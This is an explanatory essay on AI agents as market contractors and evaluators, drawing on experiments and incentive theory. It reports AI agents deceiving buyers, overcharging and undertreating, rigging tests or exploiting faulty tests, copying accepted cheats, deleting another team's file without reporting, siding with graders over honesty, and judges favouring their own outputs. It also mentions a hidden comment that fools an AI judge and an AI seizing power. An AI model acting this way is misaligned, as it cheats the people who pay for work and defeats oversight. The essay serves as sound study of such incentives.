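*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports that experiments have repeatedly found that language models in markets behave worse once honesty conflicts with profit. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this in the market Dulleck and colleagues used, with GPT-5.1 playing all four sellers and all four buyers.

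Erlei and Meub gave some sellers no goal and told others to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the buyer's and seller's combined earnings. They ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of goal and rules. They also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds per condition, but left out liability because it had already prevented undertreatment in the one-round markets.

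In one round without safeguards, sellers with no stated goal and those told to maximise their own earnings always planned to undertreat and overcharge. Their average prices for a large treatment were 8 and 7 respectively, and no buyers traded with them. With liability, every buyer traded, although these sellers still overcharged whenever they could.

When buyers could see the treatment, sellers told to maximise their own earnings charged an average of 5 and 9, a markup of 3 either way. Many of these sellers still planned to cheat and the buyers stayed away, although in theory the sellers should have been honest and the buyers should have accepted. In the same condition, sellers with no stated goal charged 4 and 7, which rewards undertreatment. Every buyer accepted, although a buyer who expects undertreatment gains only 1 on average at those prices and could have had 1.6 by staying out. Erlei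 and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at how low the prices were and ignored what the markups implied about the seller.

As the first part of the four-step argument predicts, sellers cut their prices over the 16 rounds, and from the fourth round onward almost all buyers traded with sellers that were maximising their own earnings. The table compares these markets with the human ones, without safeguards or reputation. Profits are averages per person and round.

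| Sellers | Price paid | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.35 | 73% | 79% | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 4.66 | 99.8% | 62% | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 3.95 | 100% | 99% | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 4.37 | 2% | 4% | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, joint earnings | 3.43 | 6% | 7% | −0.82 | 6.23 |

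Prices were lower, but undertreatment was nearly universal. Buyers did better than in the human market only because they paid less for bad work. Human and AI sellers' profits are not fully comparable, because human sellers received 1.6 in a round without customers and AI sellers received nothing.

Competition reduced the surplus in these markets but did not remove it. The theoretical price for the large treatment without safeguards is 3, and prices never fell that far. A defender of the four-step argument could say that sellers cheated because they still had something to gain.

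But the markets in which buyers could see the treatment came closer to zero surplus. Sellers that maximised their own earnings received an average of 2.67 per job, only 0.67 more than a small treatment costs, and they undertreated 97% of the buyers with large problems. Competition had driven the price of the large treatment below its cost of 6, which gave sellers a reason to cheat because they would have lost money by providing it.

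Reputation had inconsistent effects. When buyers could recognise individual sellers, undertreatment by sellers with no stated goal fell from 99.8% to 87%, and the buyers earned more. With sellers that were maximising their own earnings, undertreatment stayed at 100% and the buyers' average profit fell from 2.50 to 0.87, just over half of what they would have earned by staying out of the market.

The instructions mattered far more than the rules. Sellers told to care about fairness or joint earnings rarely undertreated anyone, but without safeguards they broke even or lost money, so a profit-seeking owner would have little reason to give such instructions. When buyers could see the treatment, however, sellers told to be fair earned 0.85 per round, compared with 0.54 for those told to maximise their own earnings.

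All four sellers in a market had the same instructions, so that result doesn't show that honest sellers would win in open competition. But Erlei and Meub describe an earlier experiment by Erlei in which people who cared about their customers outcompeted selfish rivals by delegating their decisions to a language model. The customers could see the goal the seller had given the model, so an instruction to be fair may help a seller win business if buyers can check it.

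Every market had four sellers, so the experiment can't show how these agents would have behaved without rivals. It also used a single model, now replaced by newer ones, which was told to pretend to be a participant in an experiment. An agent doing real work for an owner might act differently. Buyers trained to study markups might reject offers that reward cheating, which would give sellers a reason to change their prices.

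### When the buyer judges the work

The buyers in these experiments could be careless or gullible but couldn't cheat. In many agent markets, the buyer decides whether the work deserves payment, so it also has a stake in that decision.

In the running example, a buyer that can reject the work and keep its money gains 75 by giving a bad verdict. If it can also use the rejected code, it gets the repair for nothing. The buyer gains what the contractor loses, so competition reduces both stakes by only a quarter, from 100 to 75.

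*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market of 25 agents in which buyers had this temptation. The agents ran on five different models, and each could be both buyer and contractor. They traded real tasks, such as editing documents, querying data and writing code that calls other software. Contractors submitted sealed bids with a price and a written proposal. The buyer chose a contractor based on price, record and approach, and that contractor paid its own computing costs.

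After delivery, the buyer inspected the work without seeing its true score and paid between half and all of the bid. The buyer kept any money it withheld and received the finished work either way.

The guaranteed half lowers the contractor's stake in the verdict, as an advance does. In the running example, the break-even price would be about 66.7, and only 33.3 of that would depend on the verdict. The buyer would also gain only 33.3 from an unfair rejection.

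Buyers in *Diagon* recognised excellent work and obvious failures but judged anything in between poorly. For work that scored above 0 but below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. For 14% of adequate work, which scored at least 0.5, buyers paid less than 95% of the bid, the threshold Liu and colleagues use for underpayment.

These figures don't show how much of the underpayment was deliberate, because an honest buyer that misjudges the work and a dishonest one that wants to save money would leave similar records. Contractors would have to allow for both. If the buyer in the running example paid nothing for failed work and wrongly rejected 14% of the work that deserved to pass, the chance of payment would fall from 0.8 to 0.688, and the contractor's break-even price and stake would rise from 75 to about 87.

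Reputation may restrain buyers somewhat. The market recorded what each agent had paid, and agents that had paid a larger share of the bids tended to be richer at the end, with a correlation of 0.44. But the models that judged work well may also have been better at bidding and doing the tasks, so fair payment was not necessarily what made them rich. An independent evaluator that doesn't keep the withheld money would remove the buyer's temptation more directly.

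Liu and colleagues also told some agents to be honest or collaborative, but this did not consistently reduce payment problems. The sellers in Erlei and Meub's experiment responded much more strongly to instructions, probably in part because they knew exactly what each buyer needed and only had to decide whether to provide it. A buyer in *Diagon* had to judge the quality of a document or data analysis, and even an honest agent can get that wrong.

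The market delivered better work than a version in which each agent did its own tasks, and it produced 1.58 times as much value per task after computing costs. Every six rounds, it normally removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest. But when Liu and colleagues increased competitive pressure by replacing three agents every three rounds, both quality and wealth fell sharply.

The fall fits the theory of reputation, since an agent that expects to be replaced soon has little future income to protect. Another possible explanation is that faster replacement left the market with fewer kinds of specialist, because each new agent inherited its parent's model and skills. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues also didn't vary the number of bidders, so the result concerns the threat of elimination and not price competition.

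When agents in another test could see which model their trading partners ran on, they traded much less with agents that used other models, and the work did not improve. A buyer in a market with 25 potential contractors can therefore get much less competition than expected.

### Sellers that set out to deceive

The number of sellers can also be misleading because one owner may control several of them. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve AI sellers and twelve AI buyers. One deceiver controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. When buyers' ratings lowered the reputation of one of these sellers below a set level, the deceiver replaced it with a new identity that had a good starting reputation.

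When the deceiver controlled three of the twelve sellers, it took less than 5% of the revenue. When it controlled nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers ran on. Buyers avoided most of its offers, but they also traded less, making about six bids per round instead of ten. With nine sellers under the deceiver's control, the market had only four independent parties, although twelve sellers looked like healthy competition.

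Karten and colleagues studied price competition in a separate market where five AI-run firms sold an identical product. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, mostly after cutting prices below cost. No firm run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. Letting customers compare more firms led to more bankruptcies. After the price war, the surviving Gemini firms charged more than three times what the product cost them.

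The product always had the same quality, so sellers in this market could not cheat on it. But where sellers choose how much work to do, a price below the cost of good work would force them to either take a loss or do less, as it did in Erlei and Meub's experiment.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much dishonest sellers can earn in *BazaarBench*. They simulated a second-hand marketplace with 100 AI agents, then gave 20 of them new instructions for a week. Some groups of 20 received ordinary instructions, which included describing items truthfully. Other groups were told to get money from other agents by methods such as listing items they didn't own.

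Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals these sellers agreed to ended in a completed sale of an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the sellers were instructed to exploit others, the share rose to 33.4%, and average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33. Most of the extra money came from selling items they had never had.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings, assuming that buyers who inspected an item before confirming the sale would notice any such problem and refuse to buy. Average earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others. Checking the goods before paying would have removed almost all the gain from dishonesty, without any change in prices. But the calculation assumes that buyers who inspect an item never miss a problem, and an AI judge reading a long piece of code will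 miss some faults.

Pressure to complete deals had a smaller effect. When Wang and colleagues gave agents sales targets and deadlines, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107. The number of deals also rose by about a third, which explains part of the increase. A contractor that must win jobs to survive might face similar pressure, but the experiment didn't vary the number of rivals.

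Instructions to exploit others raised the share of deals that ended in such sales from 13.9% to 55.5% with GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 agents had the same opportunities to make money by deceiving buyers.

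## Does an AI contractor have interests that its pay does not measure?

The GPT-5.4 agents in Wang and colleagues' marketplace deceived buyers much more often than the GPT-5.5 agents under the same instructions, and the size of the gain can't explain the difference. Asking who gains when an AI contractor gets a good verdict may help explain it.

So far, "the contractor" has meant the agent together with its owner. If the contractor in the running example charges 100 for a job and makes an average profit of 20, the owner gets that profit. The model that did the work normally owns nothing. But its training may have rewarded good verdicts, which makes the behaviour that earned them more likely. Training may also have left the model with a lasting preference for certain outcomes, such as passing a test.

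| | What a good verdict brings | Effect of cutting the price from 100 to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The payment | The surplus disappears and the stake falls by a quarter |
| Training process | A higher reward for whatever the agent did | Depends on the reward and the training method |
| Model | Whatever it has learned to prefer, if anything | None, unless it has learned to prefer money |

An auction directly affects only the AI's owner. This still matters because an agent may serve its owner's interest even if it gains nothing itself. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer service agents. It first confirmed that the agent knew what a customer was entitled to, then introduced an incentive to deny it. Some models made false claims without being told to lie, and the rate varied a lot between model families.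 An AI contractor that knows its owner will lose 75 if the work fails might behave the same way, and a lower price would at least reduce the owner's loss.

### Does a lower price change what training teaches?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a basic version called REINFORCE. After each attempt, it changes every parameter w of the model by:

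change in w = α × (r − b) × ∂ ln π / ∂w

Here r is the reward, π is the probability the model gave to its behaviour, and α is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. The last factor points in the direction that makes the behaviour more likely. The behaviour becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline b, and less likely if it is below.

Williams proved that these changes raise the expected reward on average, whatever the baseline, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on what the model does in that attempt. The baseline drops out because the last factor averages zero over everything the model might do:

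Σ π × (∂ ln π / ∂w) = Σ ∂π / ∂w = ∂(Σ π) / ∂w = 0

The probabilities sum to 1 for every value of w, so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. It can only make learning more or less noisy.

This application to procurement is derived from Williams's theorem, which doesn't concern prices, and is not an experimental result. Suppose an owner trains its agent on the profit from each job. At a price of 100, a pass brings 40 and a fail brings −60, for an average of 20. If the buyer charges a fee of 20 for the right to do the job, a pass brings 20, a fail brings −80, and the average is zero. The fee is the same whether the agent passes or fails, so it works like a baseline. A pass is still worth 100 more than a fail, and a trick that costs nothing and raises the chance of passing by 0.1 still adds 10 to the average reward. The agent therefore learns that good verdicts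 raise its reward, just as it did before the fee.

A lower price works differently because the owner loses the 25 only when the work passes. A pass now brings 15 and a fail −60, so the difference falls from 100 to 75. Under Williams's method, the average change shrinks by a quarter but keeps its direction, so the agent learns the same trick more slowly. The owner could cancel this slowdown by raising α by a third.

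Some newer methods cancel it automatically. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The quantity that takes the place of r − b is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that the group consists of five attempts, that four of them pass, and that the reward is simply the payment:

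| | Price 100 | Price 75 | Price 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | 80 | 60 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| Advantage of a pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of a fail | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The price multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. This too is a derivation, since *DeepSeekMath* was about training a model to solve mathematics problems. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved a result in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that supports the same point for rewards of 1 and 0. The GRPO update for a group is the contrast between its passing and failing attempts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the verdicts. With k passes in G attempts, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, or 0.4 in the example. It is zero only if every attempt gets the same verdict.

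The cancellation fails if the reward also includes costs that differ between attempts. If the trick costs 8, the agent gains 2 on average by using it at a price of 100 and loses 0.5 at a price of 75, so it could learn to stop using the trick after a price cut. But that applies only to tricks that cost between 7.5 and 10, the same narrow range as for a contractor that calculates its profit before acting.

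Some developers leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that it gives some questions more weight than others, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops it. Without the division, a lower price shrinks the update. However, Adam, a very common method for applying updates, scales each one by the typical size of recent ones, which would offset much of the effect of a lasting price cut.

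In many cases, the agent is not trained on the price it is paid. Bay and Yearick describe the usual arrangement for reasoning models, in which an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An agent trained this way has already learned to get good verdicts from a checker before it enters the market, and the auction doesn't change that unless the owner keeps training the agent on its earnings.

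### What models learn about graders

A model that earns high rewards in training may have learned to do good work or to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of code and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it read that graders reward, the model gives more weight to the grader's preferences than to the other authority's.

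The researchers applied this to successive versions of a model from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The difference between the copies stayed small when the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the company's leadership.

They then ran two tests of honesty. In the first, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more than the early version's beliefs did. In the second, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, and the result was similar.

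These versions came from before any safety training, and o3 is an old model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in agents that people can hire. Still, the effect appeared without anyone offering the models money. If a contractor has this tendency and treats the buyer's evaluator as a grader, it will have as strong an interest in a good verdict at a price of 5 as at 100. It might also behave well when it believes that the evaluator rewards honesty, but a buyer couldn't count on this for work that the evaluator doesn't check.

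### Cheating without pay

Tests of ordinary tasks show how often agents cheat when they have no financial stake. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes one such test, with 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, met the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

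| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among nearby models means little. But margins that size can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. None of these models had a financial stake, yet some hardly ever cheated while others cheated in most runs.

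The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in its tests of hacking skills, although it hadn't prompted any model to cheat. It counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went beyond the permitted scope. An AI monitor searched the records for these actions and may have missed some. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models took forbidden shortcuts. When the testers asked about these actions afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

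*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a controlled study, gives a better idea of what triggers cheating. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which honest code could not pass, and told them not to write code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule.

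In teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence, and agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 cases when Vaid removed it.

Every escrow contract for AI work contains some version of that sentence, because the contract has to state that approval releases the payment. In Vaid's experiment, the sentence had a large effect even though no payment was attached. An AI contractor might therefore react to the rule that a pass counts, regardless of how much the pass pays.

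Agents also learned to cheat from each other. When the team's shared record showed a cheat that had passed the tests, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced this copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw one of these cheats after the review then cheated too.

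Vaid suggests that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it, and that they also learn a working method from the record. Learning from the record would explain why agents copy rejected cheats. A market that publishes its contractors' finished work could spread cheats in the same way, even if the evaluator caught most of them.

Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So a model can resist this pressure, although Vaid notes that in an earlier study an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments also used only programming problems with a single faulty test.

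### Do models respond to the size of a reward?

Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 studies of people to estimate how much each extra dollar changes lying. No comparable body of evidence exists for language models. Few experiments vary the size of a payment, bonus or threat and then measure a model's honesty. Most incentive experiments compare an incentive with no incentive, or one kind of incentive with another.

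Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play two-player games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which they could send the other player a message about what they would do. All of the models misrepresented their actions in some conditions, and they were generally more likely to do so when they benefited from it. This shows that models respond to whether deception is profitable. Cutting the price from 100 to 75 might not change their behaviour, because deception that costs little would still be profitable.

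*DecepEval* (2026) compared reasons to deceive in tasks where agents use software tools. Offering a gain produced the most deception in eight of nine models. Pressure produced the least in all seven models not made by DeepSeek, while the two DeepSeek models deceived in more than 70% of cases under every condition. The formulas for the stake treat a payment of 20 for passing and a penalty of 20 for failing as equal. If contractors respond more strongly to possible gains, a penalty might tempt them less than an equal bonus. But *DecepEval* was not designed to match gains and threats in size, so it can't show whether this is true.

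Money can also affect effort. *Artificial Effort* (2026) makes a verbal offer of money to some models and not others, and gives some models in each group a human persona. It measures how accurately the models solve puzzles, but not their honesty.

How long an AI contractor reasons may affect its honesty more than its pay does. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models recommend deception less often when they reason before answering, and that the effect grows with the length of the reasoning. But Taylor and Bergen found that models with better reasoning skills misrepresented their actions more. Both results can hold, because the first concerns how long a model reasons and the second compares more and less capable models. The first result would be a problem for price competition, because a contractor can lower its bid by using fewer tokens for reasoning.

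In the most direct test of whether money affects a model's behaviour, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus tasks that conflicted with its preferences. They wanted to see whether the chance to object would stop it from lying to them. In some cases, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that the model accepted such offers more than 75% of the time and that the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a promise to pass its objections on to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

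The result suggests that an offer of money can influence a model for reasons other than the money. It comes from one old model, and the money would have gone to charity. A more useful experiment for procurement would repeat Vaid's test with payments of 5, 75 and 100 for a pass, some of them real, and count how often agents exploit the faulty test.

### Judges that prefer their own work

Interests that pay doesn't measure can also affect the evaluator. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, rate summaries of news articles. The models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models and people, although human readers considered the summaries equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew as they got better at recognising it.

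The judges earned nothing from this. They may simply have applied the same standards when judging as when writing, so their own work looked right to them. Newer models could be better or worse at this. Summaries are also harder to check than code with tests.

In a market, a contractor that runs on the same model as the judge could underbid an equally good rival. The contractor with the persuasive report could do the same, but it would have to spend money on persuasion. More competition would only speed up the move to the judge's own model.

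### Can a buyer offer a model something it wants?

Greenblatt and Fish's offer was a small trial of an idea described in Transformer. Some safety researchers propose paying AI systems, with money or computing time, to work in good faith or to reveal that they have been working against their developers. An AI that could cause trouble but was unsure of success might prefer a guaranteed payment to a risky attempt at seizing power.

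Supporters don't need to prove that models have feelings or desires. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks it is enough if AIs "act like they're able to make deals". On this view, a model counts as wanting money if an offer of money changes what it does.

A model has reason to doubt an offer of payment, because developers often deceive models in tests. It is also unclear whether a deal with one running copy of a model binds the others, which matters in procurement if one copy submits the bid and another does the work. Payment can also create the behaviour it is meant to expose. A promise of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming could give a model a reason to scheme and keep the evidence.

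If models do want something, the effect of an auction depends on what they want. A model that wanted money and could keep its pay would have the same stake in the verdict as an owner, and competition would lower that stake from 100 to 75. A model that wanted good marks, or access to certain systems, would keep its motive however little it was paid. It might even underbid its rivals, like the contractor with an outside interest. The buyer may also be unable to give the model what it wants, since only a model's trainer can give it a high reward in training. The dispute over agency rents doesn't cover such a motive either, because it concerned what AI agents earn.

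The opposing view is that models don't want money and only play characters who do. In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that people should understand chatbots' behaviour as role play. They weren't discussing markets, but Erlei and Meub's experiments fit the idea well, since the same model cheated or dealt fairly depending on its instructions. A lasting desire for money would probably persist when the instructions changed.

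Role-play is a less convincing explanation for the cheating in Vaid's experiments, where the instructions forbade cheating and mentioned no profit. The theory would fit almost any behaviour if it also covered agents playing programmers who wanted their code accepted. A buyer that pays 75 for fake work also loses the money whether the contractor wanted it or was playing a role.

If an AI agent's profit-seeking is role-play, its instructions affect its behavior more than the price does. An agent playing a ruthless seller will use any profitable trick whether the price is 75 or 100, while one playing a fair seller may use none at either price. But the agent's owner, who does care about money, chooses both the model and the instructions.

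Suppose an owner can choose between a model that never cheats and one that cheats in 60% of jobs, and that cheating raises the chance of passing from 0.8 to 0.9. The second model passes 86% of the time. If the two cost the same to run, the second earns the owner an extra 6 per job at a price of 100, 4.5 at a price of 75, and 0.3 at a price of 5. A lower price weakens the owner's reason to pick the model that cheats, but only in proportion to the stake, and it does nothing about an owner who picks that model without knowing it cheats.

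## What removes the stake more directly than a lower price?

An auction changes how much a contractor earns. A buyer can also change what the pay depends on, who checks the work, and how often. Each of these changes can affect the contractor's stake in the verdict, its reasons to work well, and the evaluator's reasons to judge honestly. Improving one of these three often worsens another.

### Flat pay

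Suppose the buyer pays 60 on delivery, whatever the verdict. As before, paying the same for a pass and a fail removes the contractor's stake, along with its financial reason to take care. An honest contractor makes no profit, while one that submits the fake, which costs 5, keeps 55.

Flat pay also works badly with bidding, because a contractor that plans to skip the work can win by asking for almost nothing. The buyer has to set the fee and choose the contractor some other way.

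Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain when a buyer should accept these drawbacks. In their model, pay has two parts:

pay = α × measured performance + β

The rate α sets how much the contractor gains from a better measurement, so a higher α means a larger stake. The fixed sum β only determines how the two sides share the gains and doesn't affect the contractor's choices. Bidding would lower only β, as in the earlier auctions for incentive contracts.

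Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best α can be zero, even if the buyer has a good measure of performance and the contractor responds strongly to pay. This can happen when the contractor must divide attention among several parts of a job and the buyer can measure only some of them.

For example, the buyer of the payment module may want code that passes its tests and is easy to maintain, but only the tests produce a score. Suppose each quality is worth 20 times the square root of the attention the contractor gives it, and a contractor on flat pay splits 10 units of attention equally between the two. The work is then worth about 89. Now suppose the buyer adds a bonus for test results, and the contractor raises its attention to 14 units but spends them all on the tests. The work is then worth only about 75, although the buyer pays more for it.

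Distortion is an extreme case of this because it takes up attention but improves only the measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. Their theory would also explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage.

Flat pay works only if the contractor does decent work without a reward for the result. The AI models in Gray Swan's tests did their tasks without pay, and some rarely cheated. But the model's owner pays for the computing, and on a flat fee it would save money by switching to a cheaper model. The buyer could prevent this by running the model on its own account and paying a metered charge for computing. The owner would then have no stake in the verdict and nothing to gain from skimping. It would, however,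 gain if the agent used more tokens than necessary.

Sometimes a small bonus is enough. In an earlier example, basic work cost 52, and extra care cost 8 and raised the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9. A fee of 42 plus a bonus of 20 for passing would just cover a careful contractor's costs and give it just enough reason to take care. Its stake would be 20, compared with 66.7 if its whole payment depended on passing. But the buyer must be able to confirm that the contractor did the basic work. Otherwise, a contractor could submit the fake and make 43 on average (42 + 0.3 × 20 − 5).

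Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest ways to reduce the conflict without changing the pay. The buyer can divide the job so that one agent does the easily measured parts for performance pay and another does the rest for a flat fee. It can also restrict what the contractor can do. For example, an agent that can't read the test files can't write code that recognises them, however much a pass is worth.

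### Random audits

A buyer that wants to keep performance pay can audit a random share of the jobs, checking them more thoroughly than the evaluator did. If an audit always detects distortion, a contractor that cares only about money has no reason to distort when:

probability of an audit × penalty ≥ gain from distortion

Suppose the most a contractor can lose is a deposit of 50. At a price of 100, the hidden comment that fools the AI judge is worth 10 to the contractor, so the buyer needs to audit 20% of jobs to deter it. At the competitive price of 75, the trick is worth 7.5, and the buyer needs to audit only 15%. If an audit costs 20, competition reduces the average cost of auditing from 4 to 3 per job. But without any audits, the contractor would still use the trick, even at the lower price. If audits detected only half of all tricks, the buyer would have to double both rates.

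Unlike the earlier penalties for failing, this one takes a contractor's deposit only if an audit proves distortion, so an honest contractor whose work fails keeps its deposit. As long as auditors rarely accuse honest contractors, the penalty doesn't raise an honest contractor's break-even price or its stake in the verdict.

Competition has the opposite effect on audits meant to catch faked work. A contractor that fakes the work also gives up the profit from doing it honestly, and competition shrinks that profit.

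| Price | Gain from the hidden comment | Audit rate needed | Extra profit from a fake | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 75 | 7.5 | 15% | 17.5 | 35% |

At a price of 100, auditing 20% of jobs deters both kinds of cheating, but at 75 the buyer has to audit 35%. The audits also have to include rejected work, because only 30% of fakes pass. Even if the buyer audited every approved job, a faker would lose only 15 on average, less than the 17.5 it gains.

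A buyer may also be tempted to stop auditing, because audits that deter all cheating never find any, and quietly dropping them would save money. Contractors that expect this will cheat. A market platform could prevent this by choosing which jobs to audit in a public random draw and ordering the audits itself.

### Contracts with a second opinion

*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies how to design such checks when the buyer can also change the payment after seeing the result. In one example, a buyer pays an AI service to write code but can't see whether the service used an advanced model or a cheap one. Compiling the code gives a rough indication at almost no cost, and a human expert can give a better one for a fee. The contract states when the buyer will consult the expert and what it will pay the service in each case.

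A second opinion sometimes costs as much as the whole gain from trade. In one example, good work costs the contractor 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, a gain of 1, but only an inspection that also costs 1 can distinguish it from bad work.

Random inspection should make this cheaper, but Garbuz and colleagues found that it can leave the buyer without a best contract. Suppose that a repair costs the contractor 60, that an inspection costs 20, and that the buyer pays only if it inspects the work and finds it genuine. The buyer can then inspect less often and pay more each time:

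| Chance of inspection | Payment for genuine work if inspected | Average payment | Average cost of inspection | Buyer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 0.2 | 60.2 |

However rarely the buyer inspects, it could lower its total cost by inspecting even less often. The cost approaches 60 but never reaches it. No terms are therefore best for the buyer, so the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the buyer would commit first to its best terms. Garbuz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever inspection costs money and the buyer couldn't do just as well without it.

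No real buyer would offer the terms in the lower rows of this table. As Garbuz and colleagues point out, the payments would exceed any budget, and even a slightly risk-averse contractor would refuse. The contractor in the last row expects no profit, yet 6,000 depends on what the inspector reports.

Garbuz and colleagues offer two ways to restore an equilibrium. The first is to allow an inspection to lower the payment but never raise it. An audit that can only cost the contractor its deposit works this way. The limit on the deposit matters because without it, the buyer could replace a 15% audit rate and a penalty of 50 with a rate of 0.1% and a penalty of 7,500.

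If the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate, it will inspect at random only when the payment it expects to save equals the cost of inspecting. In a numerical example, the buyer's total cost was 6.6 with a fixed inspection rule, 6.375 when inspections could only lower the payment, and 6.315 when the buyer couldn't commit to a rate. Random inspection saved the buyer only 3% to 4% compared with the fixed rule.

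Under the second solution, the buyer inspects because it hopes to pay less. If the buyer also judges the results, it gains by finding faults. A second opinion can therefore make the contractor more honest but also give the buyer a reason to judge unfairly.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Competition between auditors was strong, and factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At such low prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the required measurements.

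Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning.
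- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms. The factories also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it the most. In procurement terms, the factories are like contractors who did better work because they could no longer count on a falsely favorable evaluation.

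The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three together and added the fourth for all the auditors in the new system. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without repeat measurements would leave room for bribes, and repeat measurements would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients.

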